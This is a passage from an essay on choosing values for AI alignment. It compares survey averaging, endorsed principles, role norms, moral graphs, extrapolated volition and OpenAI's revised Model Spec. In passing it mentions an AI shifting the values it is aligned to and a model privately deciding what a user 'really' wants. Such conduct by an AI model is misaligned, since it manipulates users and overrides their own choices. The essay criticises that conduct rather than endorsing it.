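After ten years, support has risen by only 0.45 points instead of 1, and it can never rise by more than 0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strong the pull would be. A new survey would make matters worse if developers took the lack of change as proof that the original target was right.

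Repeating the survey every year and updating the target removes most of this effect. In the same example, support then rises by about 0.85 points in ten years. But the updated target would follow a change for the worse just as closely, including one caused by a government or by the AI itself. Klingefjord and colleagues also object that averages don't account for moral learning. If a few people have understood something that most have not, their insight moves the average only slightly.

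### Principles that people accept or need

Gabriel and Ghazavi also prefer values to instructions, intentions or preferences as a target, but they don't think developers can work out the right values from people's existing opinions alone. They aim for social value alignment, which means building AI around principles that the people it affects widely endorse. For technology with global reach, they hope for principles that people from very different traditions could accept, each for their own reasons.

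They insist that this agreement must come from inclusive discussion, partly because people have a right to take part and partly because nobody knows the whole truth. They cite a concern that existing guidelines for ethical AI, which converge on values such as transparency, fairness and privacy, don't represent everyone affected. Survey data could help organise the discussion by suggesting where agreement is likely and showing whose views are missing. It can't replace the discussion, because people may change their answers once they hear from those who disagree.

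Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, start from what humanity needs in order to exist rather than from people's opinions. They arrive at five values: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. They defend each by considering its opposite. For example, they consider it absurd to value extinction, because if humanity pursued it, nobody would be left to value anything.

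This gives the majority in the last example no say over whether society should survive, which is an advantage over averaging. But the argument shows only that valuing requires people who value. Someone could accept this and still deny that there ought to be such people, so the is–ought gap remains. The five values also apply to groups, so they don't determine what the worker should do, and a society can survive for centuries while mistreating a minority. Hou and Green accept that developers need more specific principles to apply the values. Surveys could inform those principles, for instance by showing what people in different places expect from education. They could also show whether the public accepts the five values, though on Hou and Green's account public rejection wouldn't refute the values.

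### What a good assistant does

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should negotiate them. They think developers already do something similar. When companies pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, they usually ask which answer is more helpful or truthful, and the raters apply that standard instead of saying what they would want for themselves.

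The standard for a general assistant is the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits when it is unsure what the user values, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system instead prompts the model to recommend one side. On the role-based view, the assistant should explain clearly what resigning would mean for the income and the parent, and the worker's value profile should at most affect which consequences it explains first.

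The approach explains why a manager who loves power doesn't need a power-loving assistant. It also protects the tenants, if respect for others is part of the role. But a role can include bad norms, as the role of a hotel clerk did where hotels refused black guests. People then have to negotiate better norms, and a majority could again outvote a minority. Researchers can help by asking people what they expect of an assistant, a doctor's AI or a system that approves loans. The surveys about which values people want AI to have suggest that answers to these questions are more relevant to developers than scores on a general value scale.

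### Wiser values and longer reflection

Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging because it loses the context in which each value is useful. A person may value frankness between friends and tact at a funeral, and a single score for honesty covers both. Their alternative is a moral graph, which they build in three steps:

1. A chatbot interviews people about a specific request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response.
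2. It summarises each answer on a card. One person's value might be helping the girl to choose without imposing an agenda, and another's might be helping her find people with more life experience.
3. Participants see two cards and say which value is wiser in that context. Each judgement becomes an arrow in the graph from one value to the other.

They call value A wiser than value B if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, perhaps because A captures what was important about B. In the worker's case, people might start with a card about always being at the parent's bedside, then decide that a card about making sure the parent never feels abandoned is wiser. The second value explains why being at the bedside matters, and it also allows a good nurse to be there instead.

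In a trial with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% considered the final graph fair, even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top although nobody had labelled these women experts. These results are good evidence that people accept the process, but weaker evidence that the top values are wise, because a majority that ranks equality low could judge its own values wiser too. The trial also covered only one country, and no model was trained on the graph.

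Value scales could help detect this problem. If nearly everyone who calls one card wiser than another scores high on tradition, the arrow may reflect their existing priorities. The arrow is more likely to reflect something people have learned if those with very different value profiles agree on it.

Smart and colleagues take the concern for context further, arguing that values get their meaning from particular societies and situations. They think alignment researchers should learn from anthropologists, whom the field has largely ignored. They judged that only 3% of the papers they reviewed described values in their social setting. They also consider Schwartz's theory too individualistic and ultimately monistic. It resolves conflicts between values by ranking them by importance, which in their view reduces all value to one dimension.

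The charge of monism isn't convincing. Someone can rank benevolence above security without thinking that both are good for the same reason, and Schwartz treats them as separate goals. The charge better fits some uses of the scores, such as formulas that multiply each value by its relevance and pick the highest number. The critics also complain that only 29 of the 94 papers stated how many people had rated a model's answers. A proper value survey avoids this problem because it reports who was asked and how many. Anthropologists could use such surveys to choose which communities to study in depth, then explain what a high score for tradition means there.

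A more ambitious idea is to align AI with the values people would reach after long reflection. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a well-known version, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Such reflection could correct both the majority's prejudice and the low hopes of the woman who never studied. But nobody can check what people would want under these conditions, and different ways of reflecting might lead to different results.

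Reflection has some public support. A survey of 1,000 Americans, designed before the release of ChatGPT, compared five ways of choosing instructions for an assistant, a government adviser and a robot. Letting the company decide was very unpopular in all three cases. Following the users' own values was popular, except for the government adviser. The most popular option overall was an AI that considers many possible outcomes and takes the action it believes best for society. However, respondents had to imagine an extremely wise AI, and few people would object to the best outcome before hearing what it is. Surveys like this can show whether people would accept a procedure. Value scores could also give the reflection a starting point, but they don't show what conclusions it would lead to.

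### A developer's principles with room for users' values

In practice, developers decide which values their models should follow. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The document is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, the companies that build on its models give directions within them, and users direct the work within both sets of limits.

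None of the five is a score from a value scale, but a user's own values still matter. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example about comparing job offers. The model may use a priority the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states this assumption and lets the person correct it. A developer could treat a questionnaire score the same way. The assistant might tell the worker that it is giving weight to caring because of their questionnaire answers, and ask whether that is right in this case.

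The document also limits how far a model may go in predicting what people would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user might regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has made. Under the same rule, an assistant could not use the worker's high benevolence score as grounds for telling the employer to expect a resignation.

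Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the document. A more basic objection is that a company wrote the document, which is close to the option the 1,000 Americans liked least. OpenAI has invited comments on the values and trade-offs, but the people who comment are unlikely to be typical of its models' users.

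Representative surveys could correct for this, and they are most useful for setting defaults that users can change. If most people in a country prefer an assistant to raise family obligations when a worker asks about resigning, a developer could make that the default there and let the worker switch it off. A wrong default does little harm because the worker can correct it. The landlord's prospective tenants cannot change how the landlord's assistant behaves, so the rule that protects them should not depend on survey results.
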